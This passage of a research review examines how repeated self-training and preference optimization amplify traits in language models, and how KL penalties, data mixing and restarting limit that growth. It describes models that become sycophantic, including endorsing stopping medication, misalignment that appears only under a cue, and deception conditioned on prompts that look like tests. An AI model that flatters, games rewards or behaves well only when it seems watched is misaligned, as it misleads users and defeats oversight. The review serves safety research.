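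The replications support the same conclusion. Roe and colleagues reran chat configurations that had amplified once, using new random seeds. They reused the original first model in half of these runs and retrained it as well in the other half.

| Trait | Runs that amplified, same first model | Runs that amplified, retrained first model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss (decaying learning rate) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
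| Bliss (constant learning rate) | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Caution about Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness (continuing) | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The right-hand column is little evidence of whether an existing trait would grow. The researchers chose the number of starting examples so that the first model only just acquired the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the first model from the 5% score threshold to the 40% threshold. With a new random seed, the retrained model often never picked up the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The left-hand column, where the trait grew in a quarter of runs, matches the situation of a developer whose model already has a bias. But that figure is probably too high for a typical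 loop, because it comes from configurations that had already amplified once.

In supervised training, continuing from the previous round's model instead of restarting from the original made no clear difference. Hopelessness grew in 16 of 30 runs that continued and 20 of 30 that restarted. No traits amplified when Qwen3-4B trained on its own documents without restarting. In the news experiments of Wang, Cai and colleagues, however, continuing clearly strengthened political slant, though the mix of prompts also changed every round.

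Faithful or slightly lossy copying keeps unwanted traits from growing, but the losses can also weaken wanted traits. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a model became less safe when it trained by self-play on problems it had set itself. Its safe rate was 63.5% after reinforcement learning, and 52.25% when the researchers instead fine-tuned the initial model on only the correct solutions from the same self-play. Nothing in those solutions was harmful, so the model had presumably lost a habit that the training data did not exercise. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) defines this kind of loss as the refusal rate on harmful prompts falling more than a chosen margin below the *initial* model's. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss a slow decline.

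### Repeated DPO amplifies weak traits

Every DPO chain began with 100 preference pairs, each with an example of the trait as the preferred answer and the initial model's own answer as the rejected one. In later rounds, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the initial model still wrote the rejected ones. The label depended only on which model had written the answer, so training rewarded whatever distinguished the latest model from the first. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer newer versions of an assistant.

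When each round continued from the previous one, superstitious optimism and bliss rose strongly, reaching an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

The first models in these chains scored about the same as the initial model because the planted trait was too weak for the judge to detect. The trait still grew in later models, so a clean evaluation of the first model did not rule out growth. Among the repeated-training experiments, these come closest to the case of a developer whose assistant flatters in 1% of answers.

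Roe and colleagues varied the penalty strength β across five values from 0.025 to 0.4 and the number of preference pairs per round from 40 to 160. Superstitious optimism grew at every value of β when each round had at least 80 pairs. The penalty had a more visible effect on text quality. The three runs that sharply lost coherence all combined a weak penalty (0.025 or 0.05) with 120 or 160 pairs.

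The DPO loss explains why a larger β did so little. At the start of a round, the trained model and its reference are identical, so the penalty does not yet restrain the update. The push toward the preferred answers weakens only as the trained model moves away from the reference. At β = 0.4, it falls to a fifth of its starting strength once the log-ratio of the preferred answer exceeds that of the rejected one by 5.5. At β = 0.025, the difference must reach 88. Resetting the reference returns this difference to zero in every round, so the model could take another step of the same size even under the strongest penalty in the sweep.

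In a variant, the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back instead of the initial model, and the trait again grew reliably. Growth therefore doesn't require comparison with a distant starting model. DPO continues the change from the older model to the newer one, even if the judge detects no difference between them.

Chen and colleagues recommend stabilizing repeated preference training by mixing in answers from a fixed source. The initial model is a fixed source, but here its answers are used only as rejected examples, so training pushes the model away from its starting point.

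### Restarting changed the weights and the reference together

When every DPO round restarted from the initial model, superstitious optimism and misanthropy did not rise significantly above that model's level, except in one configuration. That configuration combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset in each round, and its scores stopped rising after the second round. Roe and colleagues conclude that continuing from the previous round's model causes the growth, and that restarting is an effective defense.

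The reference always changed along with the starting weights, so the experiments cover only two of the four possible combinations and can't show which change mattered.

| | Reference: initial model | Reference: previous round's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the initial weights | Little or no growth | Not tested |
| Start from the previous round's weights | Not tested | Reliable growth |

The theory of the moving reference predicts growth in the bottom right cell, because reward advantages add up from round to round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves a related result for fixed preferences. Each round of DPO with the current model as reference moves the model closer to the one the preferences favor, by at least the KL divergence between the two successive models. If the preferences favor a trait, the chain ends up at a model with that trait.

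In these experiments, however, the preferences changed as the model did, and the same mathematics makes a surprising prediction for the restarting runs. Call the initial model *P*₀, the reference *Q* and the model after round *j* *P*ⱼ. An answer is more likely to appear as the preferred one if the latest model gives it more often than the initial model does. With unlimited data and complete training, the best fit to the DPO loss is then

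$$P_j(x) \;\propto\; Q(x)\left(\frac{P_{j-1}(x)}{P_0(x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The starting weights do not appear in this formula. Each round multiplies the trait's shift in log-odds by 1/β if the reference is the initial model, or by 1 + 1/β if the reference is the previous model.

| Penalty strength (β) | Growth of the shift per round, fixed reference | Growth of the shift per round, moving reference |
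|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 11 times |
| 0.025 | 40 times | 41 times |

Both designs should therefore have amplified the trait at every value of β in the sweep. Suppose the first model flatters in 1.1% of answers instead of 1%. Flattery would reach 30% four rounds later, even with restarting, a fixed reference and β = 0.4. A fixed reference would stop this growth only if β were above 1, and with a moving reference the shift would grow at any β.

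Since the restarting runs did not behave this way, their training must have stopped far short of the optimum. This is plausible because each round had at most 160 pairs in the main sweep, and the model saw them once, in batches of two, which makes at most 80 small updates. A restarted model has only one round of updates, while a continued one accumulates them across rounds. On this reading, restarting worked mainly because it limited the total amount of training, and the reference mattered little.

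Some of the additional runs test this explanation, with mixed results. When Roe and colleagues gave restarted models 600 pairs per round at a constant learning rate, the trait rose slightly. But when they raised the learning rate up to thirtyfold, most models at the higher rates became incoherent and the trait barely grew. More training on these pairs does not simply take a restarted model to the predicted optimum. A continued chain with the initial model as a fixed reference would be a more direct test, as would a restarted model that gets as many updates as the whole continued chain.

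### Amplification and coherence

In the supervised runs, bias growth usually came with a loss of coherence. Hopeless models fell into loops of apology, and some repeated the user's prompt word for word. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice a broken model. They also found that perplexity, a standard quality measure, can hide the damage, because it stays low when a model produces repetitive, easily predicted text. They therefore also calculated it on short slices of text without the preceding context.

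Continued DPO partly avoids this tradeoff. In most of the runs where superstitious optimism grew, the judge's coherence score stayed high. The branching factor, which estimates how many plausible next words the model chooses among, rose at first along with the trait, so the models were finding more varied ways to express the trait instead of collapsing into one. The branching factor dropped only in the three runs that also lost coherence. The text still degraded in another way, as the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth round.

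The difference is likely due to how much the model had to be distorted for traits to grow. In supervised training, traits grew mostly when a model learned from a few dozen texts, and training on so little data also damages its general ability. DPO amplified traits across a wide range of ordinary settings, so traits could grow without that damage.

The deterrent is weaker for sycophancy, the one trait for which Roe and colleagues report fluent amplification in supervised runs. The models' praise was formulaic, but their answers read well on the surface even when they endorsed plans such as stopping medication. In the β sweep, stronger penalties kept the text coherent without stopping the trait, so a developer who chooses β by coherence could miss the problem. Many self-training pipelines also filter out poor answers before training, which would remove the incoherent text and might let the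 trait grow while the output stays coherent. Roe and colleagues did not test filtering.

### When the preferred answers are also the better ones

If a bias tends to accompany good answers, answer quality can't be used to detect its growth, because quality improves as the bias grows. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created this situation in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of its answers were helpful and mentioned "AI" frequently, while the rest were poor and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected one did. This happened even though GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without the keyword 79% of the time in a separate test on pairs with similar content.

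Training on these preferences raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%, with both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model. The answers also won more comparisons against the starting model's answers. Shapira and colleagues' theorem predicts the keyword's rise.

The bias also reached models that had no such link between quality and keyword. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, then trained them against reward models that had learned from the biased preference data. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers containing the keyword had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. If each percentage comes from 500 test prompts, as in the main experiments, the first rise is about five times its standard error and the second only about twice. Because the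 preference data were already biased, the experiment shows that a reward model can pass a bias to a new model, but not that repeated training would create a bias without one in the data.

Diluting the biased preferences gave little protection. When 5% of the preference pairs favored the keyword and the rest came from an ordinary human preference dataset, the bias grew about as much as with the original biased dataset. Retained data dilute a bias in supervised training, where a model that copies a mixture with 5% biased text shows the bias in about 5% of its output. A reward model instead learns to favor the keyword from the pairs that differ in it, and the other pairs probably contain too little information about the keyword to correct this.

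Hahm and colleagues kept the penalty toward the reference fixed, with β = 0.001 for reinforcement learning and 0.1 for DPO. The reinforcement learning value is so small that the penalty hardly constrains the bias. Their main reward model scored answers with the keyword 0.61 points higher, on average, than similar answers without it. At the optimum, this preference would raise the keyword's log-odds by 0.61/0.001 = 610, so practically every answer would contain it. Even with β = 1, the keyword's share would rise from 10% to 17%. If the reward models for the clean runs had a similar preference, the length of training limited the rise to 21.4%, and the penalty had almost no effect.

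### Restarting with a biased reward

Hahm and colleagues also ran five rounds with some form of all three protections. Each round restarted from the initial model, which their method also uses as the reference, and trained a new reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds so far. The keyword's share still climbed rapidly toward 100% in the first three rounds. It grew more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth, but the win rate also improved much less in the fifth.

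Restarting did not prevent the bias from growing in this loop, because one round of training was enough to amplify it from scratch. In the DPO chains of Roe and colleagues, a restarted model changed too little in one round to amplify the bias this way. The two results are consistent if restarting limits only the growth that accumulates in the weights from one round to the next.

The slowdown in the last two rounds is weaker evidence of protection than it appears. By then the model that wrote the new answers used the keyword almost everywhere, so both answers in most pairs contained it, and a reward model can learn nothing about the keyword from such pairs. Their share rose from 3% to 65% over the five rounds, while the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer had the keyword fell from 41% to 17%. Only the rejected answer had it in just 0.04% of pairs. When the two answers differed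 in the keyword, the preferred one still almost always contained it, but there were fewer such pairs. In the running example, raters would stop rewarding flattery only because nearly every answer already flattered them.

### Fresh preferences in every round

New preference labels can correct a reward model if the raters don't favor the bias. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of training with new labels, using a language model of about 410 million parameters. In each round, a much larger reward model stood in for the human raters and labeled new answers from the latest model. The researchers measured how far the scores from the small, trained reward models departed from the larger reward model's scores.

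This gap tended to narrow over the rounds, but some of it remained after four rounds in every design. Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of combining them. Restarting from the original model was robust but left less room for improvement. Chains that started from later models often failed to recover from errors made in early rounds.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments have the same confound as Roe and colleagues'. When Wolf and colleagues started a round from a later model, the penalty also pulled toward that model instead of the original one. They also held β at 0.0001, so their results tell us much more about the starting point than about the penalty. And they tracked overall reward, which could improve while a specific trait grew.

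No other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the strength of a KL penalty over several rounds while tracking a behavioral trait. The direct evidence is therefore the β sweep by Roe and colleagues, which used one small model, at most 160 preference pairs per round, and no β above 0.4.

For repeated DPO, Roe and colleagues suggest limiting how many rounds build on consecutive checkpoints. They also suggest, but have not tested, alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset. They argue that DPO's penalty acts on individual tokens and may not prevent slow drift in broader behavior. This is plausible because, in 200-token answers, a rise in flattery from 1% to 4% adds only about 0.00013 nats of KL divergence per token. Supervised training on curated answers would pull flattery toward its rate in those answers, however small each step of the drift had been. How much drift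 it could undo would depend on how many curated examples the model saw between DPO rounds, and on whether they included the kinds of question on which the model had started to flatter.

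## One-round fine-tuning experiments that measure protection and lost learning together

The repeated-training experiments give little evidence on how much the KL penalty and retained data hinder new learning. Most tracked whether a model kept its old abilities, and few taught it a new skill. Single-round experiments fill part of this gap. Researchers fine-tune a model once on data that teach a task and also cause an unwanted trait. They add a KL penalty in one run and benign data in another, then measure both the trait and how well the model learned the task.

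The trait in most of these experiments is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may also lie about facts or give dangerous medical advice.

A single round cannot show compounding. People or other models wrote most of the training data, so the model does not learn from its own output and the experiment cannot measure a per-round gain. The trait also arises differently than in the running example, where the training data contains flattery and the next model copies it. Emergent misalignment instead spreads from one kind of prompt to others, and a measure that stops this spread may do little against copying.

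### A KL penalty and mixed-in data on the same harmful datasets

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared both measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets of subtly harmful answers to ordinary requests: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to held-out questions from the dataset's field.

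In the KL runs, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the training examples, θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the original model. The coefficient λ is the penalty strength, called beta elsewhere, and Kaczér and colleagues set it to 0.1. They computed the divergence on the same examples that the model was learning from.

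In the mixing runs, they added benign conversations equal to 5% of the training set, or about 270 examples. Some runs drew these at random from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic instructions and answers. Others selected them by perplexity gap. For each candidate answer, the researchers calculated the average loss per token under the aligned model, *L*ₐ, and the average loss under three deliberately misaligned models, *L*ₘ. They ranked the answers by

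$$s = \frac{L_m - L_a}{L_a + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that keeps answers with an accidentally low *L*ₐ from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model makes much more probable than the misaligned ones do. None of the three misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model less coherent, so the researchers removed answers that opened with words such as "sorry" or "cannot".

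The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data and test questions | No measure | KL penalty | 5% random benign data | 5% selected benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: general questions | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Code: held-out coding tasks | 51.6% | 25.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Legal: general questions | 25.3% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal: held-out legal questions | 22.7% | 8.7% | 21.2% | 21.7% |
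| Medical: general questions | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Medical: held-out medical questions | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.0% | 52.4% |
| Security: general questions | 26.3% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Security: held-out security questions | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.2% | 18.2% |

On general questions, both measures removed most of the misalignment. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The paper reports both 2.2% and 3.0% for the same KL setting on the legal data, a larger difference than the one between the KL penalty and random mixing. Selected data also lost most of its advantage in the 32-billion-parameter model. After legal training, 4.0% of that model's answers were misaligned with selected data and 3.2% with random mixing. After medical training, selected data still did better than random mixing, with 7.9% misaligned answers against 11.3%, but the KL penalty left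 the fewest, at 2.5%.

At the settings in the table, neither measure brought the rate of misaligned answers back to its starting level. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers to 0.08% of the general questions, and the best result on the legal data in the table was still about ten times that rate. A single round doesn't show whether another round of training would multiply the rate again. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty brought the rate down to 0.08% or less on all four datasets, but the model then learned little of what the data taught.

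The measures also affected coherence differently. After legal training without any measure, the judge rated 22.7% of the answers to general questions as incoherent. The KL penalty reduced this to 2.3%, while with random mixing it was 20.0%. Raising the share of random benign data to 20% increased incoherence to 33.4% but reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.7%.

### Harmful behavior that the data teach directly

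Companies that let customers fine-tune their models need safeguards that still let the model learn what the customer wants to teach. Kaczér and colleagues had these companies in mind, so they counted it against a safeguard if the model failed to learn the narrow behavior in its training data. The KL penalty did poorly by this standard. It cut misaligned answers to held-out legal questions, the behavior being taught, from 22.7% to 8.7%, while data mixing barely changed the rate.

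For a self-training loop, the same result favors the penalty. The flattery in the running example is in the next model's training data, so it corresponds to the bad legal advice on legal questions and hardly at all to the misalignment on general ones. Adding 5% benign data barely reduced this kind of behavior, which agrees with the trait model, because harmful examples still made up 95% of the data. The KL penalty more than halved the behavior. However, the penalty limits everything the model learns from those examples, including useful skills.

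The results for different penalty strengths on the legal data make the tradeoff visible:

| Penalty strength (λ) | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

When the penalty strength increased from 0.03 to 0.1, misalignment fell to about a sixth on general questions and about half on legal questions, so the penalty restrained the broad trait more than the narrow one. At 0.3, the model learned almost nothing from the data. The useful range also differed between datasets. For insecure code, a strength of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left the narrow behavior almost intact, at 50.2%. On the legal data, the same strength left nearly three quarters of the general misalignment.

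### What the model could still learn

To measure lost learning on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues trained the models on three of them. Operator swap is a synthetic arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning. For example, a plus sign means multiplication and a multiplication sign means addition. FoQA tests question answering in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, on which they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

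| Task | Before training | Ordinary training | KL penalty (0.1) | 5% random benign data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with normal operators | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% | 35.9% |
| Arithmetic with swapped operators (three versions) | 0–1% | 30–38% | 0–1% | 29–38% |
| Faroese question answering | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| GSM8K with reinforcement learning | 66.3% | 90.7% | 87.7% | 91.3% |

The KL penalty completely prevented the model from learning the swapped operators, but mixing did not. Kaczér and colleagues explain that the task requires behavior far from the original model's. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the original model also scored 0% on the Faroese task, where the KL run did slightly better than ordinary training.

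The loss formula does not predict a total block on learning either. Suppose the original model gives the correct next token a probability of one in a million and almost all the rest to the old answer. With λ = 0.1, the minimum of the loss still gives the new token a probability of about 69%. With λ = 1, it gives about 9%, and an answer that needs several such tokens would almost never come out right. The penalty in these runs may therefore have been stronger than its coefficient suggests, for instance if the training code averages one term over tokens and sums the other. If so, λ = 0.1 in this study is not comparable with λ = 0.1 in another.

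The arithmetic and Faroese results come from single runs. The researchers repeated the Faroese experiment with five random seeds but without the KL penalty, and ordinary training varied by only 0.7 points. The penalty's 3-point gain is therefore probably more than noise, though nobody has confirmed it.

For GSM8K, the researchers averaged over three seeds and tested on 100 held-out problems. The KL penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points, and mixing in 20% benign data raised it by 3. Both changes are about as large as the variation between seeds. Mixing in 25% benign data gave 88.7%, 5 points below the result for 20%, and a real effect would be unlikely to reverse over so small a change. Stronger penalties clearly reduced accuracy, to 78.3% at a strength of 0.3 and to 61.3% at 1.0, below the model's score before training. These runs measured learning but no trait, so the comparison of protection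 with lost learning in reinforcement learning remains incomplete. Using penalties in production reinforcement learning involves further choices, such as when to drop the penalty.

### Protection from a small set of alignment examples

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) tested how well a limited set of good examples can protect a model while it learns something else. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and limited themselves to about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They scored each method on how often the model gave bad advice on medical questions, their measure of task learning, and how often it stayed aligned on general questions.

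The study compared seven methods. One mixed the good examples into the training data, with or without extra weight. Another added a KL penalty toward the original model on the good examples only. The rest included DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, a penalty on changes to the model's internal activations, and gradient projection, which removes the part of each update that conflicts with the good examples.

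Every method traded learning against alignment, and no setting was best on both. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best tradeoffs. Plain mixing slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving the good examples more weight restored alignment, but the model learned less of the task. Training longer with the KL penalty improved the tradeoff further.

The failure of mixing seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who removed most of the misalignment with about 270 random examples. The number of examples cannot explain the difference, but the kind might. Azarbal and colleagues took theirs from a preference dataset and later noted that some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. A more varied safety dataset worked better. The tests also differed. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 on a 100-point scale as misaligned, whereas Kaczér and colleagues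 counted only coherent answers below 30, so only the first test would count a mildly bad answer as misaligned.

A reader of the post suggested that a KL penalty should work like a larger share of good examples if the original model had written those examples. Azarbal and colleagues replied that their examples came from other sources, so mixing them in taught the model that dataset's style, while the penalty tied it to its former behavior. Kaczér and colleagues came close to testing the reader's suggestion by mixing in benign answers that the original model had written. At 5% of the data, these answers suppressed misalignment about as well as answers from other sources. In the 32-billion-parameter model on the medical data, for instance, misalignment was 11% with either kind, but the model stayed much more coherent with its own answers. The source of the examples therefore seems to matter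 more for general quality than for misalignment.

### Sycophancy without a sycophantic example

Azarbal and colleagues' other setting is closer to flattery. They trained a small model, Gemma-2-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user asked for the answer. In others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model became better at the mathematics, including a related operation absent from the data. It also began to confirm wrong answers to problems it could solve when asked directly. This tendency was strongest in mathematics but extended to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

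Filtering this dataset for flattery would have removed nothing, since every confirmation in it was true. A self-training loop that keeps only verified answers could have the same problem. If the user is right in most of the kept questions, the next model learns to agree.

The researchers used examples in which the assistant corrects a user about a capital city as alignment data. The KL penalty and the penalty on activations looked promising, and gradient projection achieved the best combination of mathematics and honesty. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals were wide, with six seeds per method. Protection also depended on the subject, as only corrections about greatest common divisors protected the model on that topic.

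They reproduced this dependence in a toy task. The model learned to color points by a rule that depended on a word given with each point. Training then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding a single word from another category to the training data usually restored accuracy on that word and little else, although one random string of letters recovered much of the accuracy on other strings. Adding five words from a category also improved accuracy on other categories, but least on negative emotions, the category closest to the positive-emotion words. By analogy, retained data protect least the behaviors most similar to the one that training is changing.

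### The prompts on which the KL term applies

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL divergence on the examples that taught the new behavior, while Azarbal and colleagues computed it on separate examples of good behavior. A penalty on the training prompts opposes whatever the data teach there, which explains the loss of narrow behavior in the tables above. When the penalty covers other prompts instead, the model can change on the task while its behavior elsewhere stays the same, to the extent that those prompts are representative.

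For the assistant that flatters, a penalty on mathematics problems would slow the learning of mathematics and restrain flattery about business plans only indirectly. A penalty on prompts that invite flattery would keep the flattery rate on those prompts near the original 1% without slowing the learning of mathematics. But the developer must already suspect flattery to choose those prompts, and the penalty is weak while the trait is still rare. This approach also fails if the useful learning and the flattery occur on the same prompts, as they would when the loop trains on ordinary conversations.

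Experiments on refusals support the idea that the choice of prompts matters. Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to prevent this on three tasks and three families of models. One method kept the model's internal activations on the customer's data close to those of the original model. Another stored some harmful requests with refusals and the original model's logits, the raw scores behind its token probabilities, and penalized changes in those scores. This second method gave the best balance of safety and performance. The two methods penalize different quantities, so the prompts are only one possible reason for the difference in results.

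Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared training on stored answers with matching a reference model, using the same 500 retained prompts for both. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row (code, German summaries and science questions), with 5,000 examples per task. One version trained on stored answers that refused the harmful requests and complied with the harmless ones. Another trained the model to match the original model's logits on the retained prompts. Each task continued from the previous weights, while the reference remained the original model. Roe and colleagues did not test that combination in their DPO chains. In this experiment, however, the tasks came from existing datasets and the model never trained on its own output.

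On Mistral, stored answers lowered the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled by an average of 51 points from the original model's level. They also raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it refused by 53 points. Matching the logits changed each share by only about 5 points. For a 51-point drop to be possible, the original Mistral must have fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests, and the pull toward the reference preserved that fault too. Llama showed the same contrast between the two methods.

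Retained answers can therefore move a disposition well past its starting level if they all lean one way. A developer who retains many answers that correct the user might end up with an assistant that contradicts people who are right. Scores on the three tasks hardly reflected this kind of side effect. When training used both stored answers and logits, the scores stayed close to those of ordinary training even though the model refused more harmless requests.

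Without protection, both models were more likely to fulfill harmful requests after the sequence than before it, and much of the variation between task orders depended on which task came last. The effect of one round is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a sequence.

A KL penalty does not always help much. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that after a series of fine-tuning tasks, Qwen2.5 fulfilled 36.7% of harmful requests without protection and 33.5% with a KL penalty. Leaving out the training examples with the largest gradients reduced the figure to 10.2%. The KL penalty's small effect could be explained by a penalty that was too weak, as the value of 0.01 was on the legal data, or by one applied to prompts unrelated to refusals.

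### Protection that ends with the penalty

A KL penalty may protect a model only while it is active. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but the misalignment returns after a small amount of training without it. Soligo's group proposes that this happens because ordinary training tends toward general harmfulness. A model could also fit harmful medical examples by becoming harmful only on medical questions, but the general solution requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable.

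If each round continues from the previous round's weights, one round without the KL penalty could undo the protection of several rounds with it. A developer might drop the penalty for one round because it blocks a new skill, as it blocked learning the swapped operators. Restarting from the initial weights avoids inheriting the fragile solution, but the training data can still carry the narrow behavior into the new model.

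### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Low rates on general questions do not show that a measure has removed a trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When they asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned at a 20% share of insecure code.

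The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, every recipe with fish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers when asked, for example, what to do when bored on a road trip. When the question mentioned a *fishing* trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall.

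These results limit what can be concluded from the protection that mixed-in data gave in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments. Benign examples may teach the model where not to misbehave, so that it still misbehaves on inputs with whatever feature distinguishes the harmful examples. If an assistant flatters mostly in response to one kind of request, such as feedback on creative writing, retained human answers to other requests could make flattery rare on a general test but leave it frequent for that kind of request.

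Later training on curated data also left some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly vanished, but with the Python instruction they still made up 0.41% of answers, about ten times the rate without it. Roe and colleagues' proposal to alternate DPO with supervised training on a curated dataset could have the same problem, though 0.41% is much lower than the rate without any treatment.

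Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, but its effect would likely depend on which prompts it uses. A penalty on separate general prompts would miss a trait that appears only with a cue, as mixed-in general data does, because neither includes the cue. A penalty on the training examples would include the cue, but it would also reduce learning, as described above. These are predictions from how the penalty works, and none of the experiments described here combined a KL penalty with such a trait.

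A tendency to deceive could depend on a cue in the same way, with the model behaving honestly whenever the prompt looks like a test. The experiments above do not include such a model and use fish recipes and Python strings only as substitutes. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, train models under a limit on KL divergence from a reference, but such a limit can also carry over deception that the reference already shows.

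### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Retained data that a model wrote may carry a trait that readers cannot see. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model with a fondness for cats wrote only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers became fond of cats too. If this happened in a self-training loop, filtering past outputs for flattery would not make them safe to accumulate, while original human text would not carry the model's hidden signal. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It depended on the rank of the LoRA adapter (the size of the small set of extra weights that many developers train instead of the whole model) and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely required the same system prompt in training and testing.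 With matching prompts, a preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% at the best rank, but it reached only about 13% with no system prompt in the test. A developer who repeats rounds with the same adapter settings and system prompt would meet both conditions without intending to.

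## Capability costs in self-improvement and reinforcement-learning pipelines

Developers who want a more capable model also have to decide how far it may move from its starting point. They usually worry about lost skills and exploited reward models, not dispositions, but their experiments show how limiting this movement affects capability. A constraint can slow learning, lower the best performance the model ever reaches, or require extra data or computation. Many of the experiments stop after a fixed number of steps, so they cannot show whether a constraint slowed the model's learning or lowered its best possible performance.

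### True reward and distance from the starting model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can be optimized against an imperfect reward model before its quality falls. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and used the smaller models' scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, its true reward first rose and then fell, while its score from the smaller reward model kept rising.

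With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* as fitted constants, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

This curve peaks at some distance *d*\*. With *u* = *d*/*d*\*, the model's gain as a fraction of the peak gain is *u*(1 − ln *u*), whatever the constants are:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain in true reward |
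|---|---|
| One tenth | 68% |
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

On this curve, stopping well short of the peak gives up little of the gain. Under the formula for the best model with a KL penalty, a trait's log-odds rise in proportion to *d* for small shifts. If flattery rises from 1% to 10% at the peak, it would reach only 3.2% at a quarter of the peak's divergence, where the model would keep 85% of the gain. This is a rough estimate, because Gao and colleagues' formula fits poorly very close to the starting point and the proportionality weakens for large shifts.

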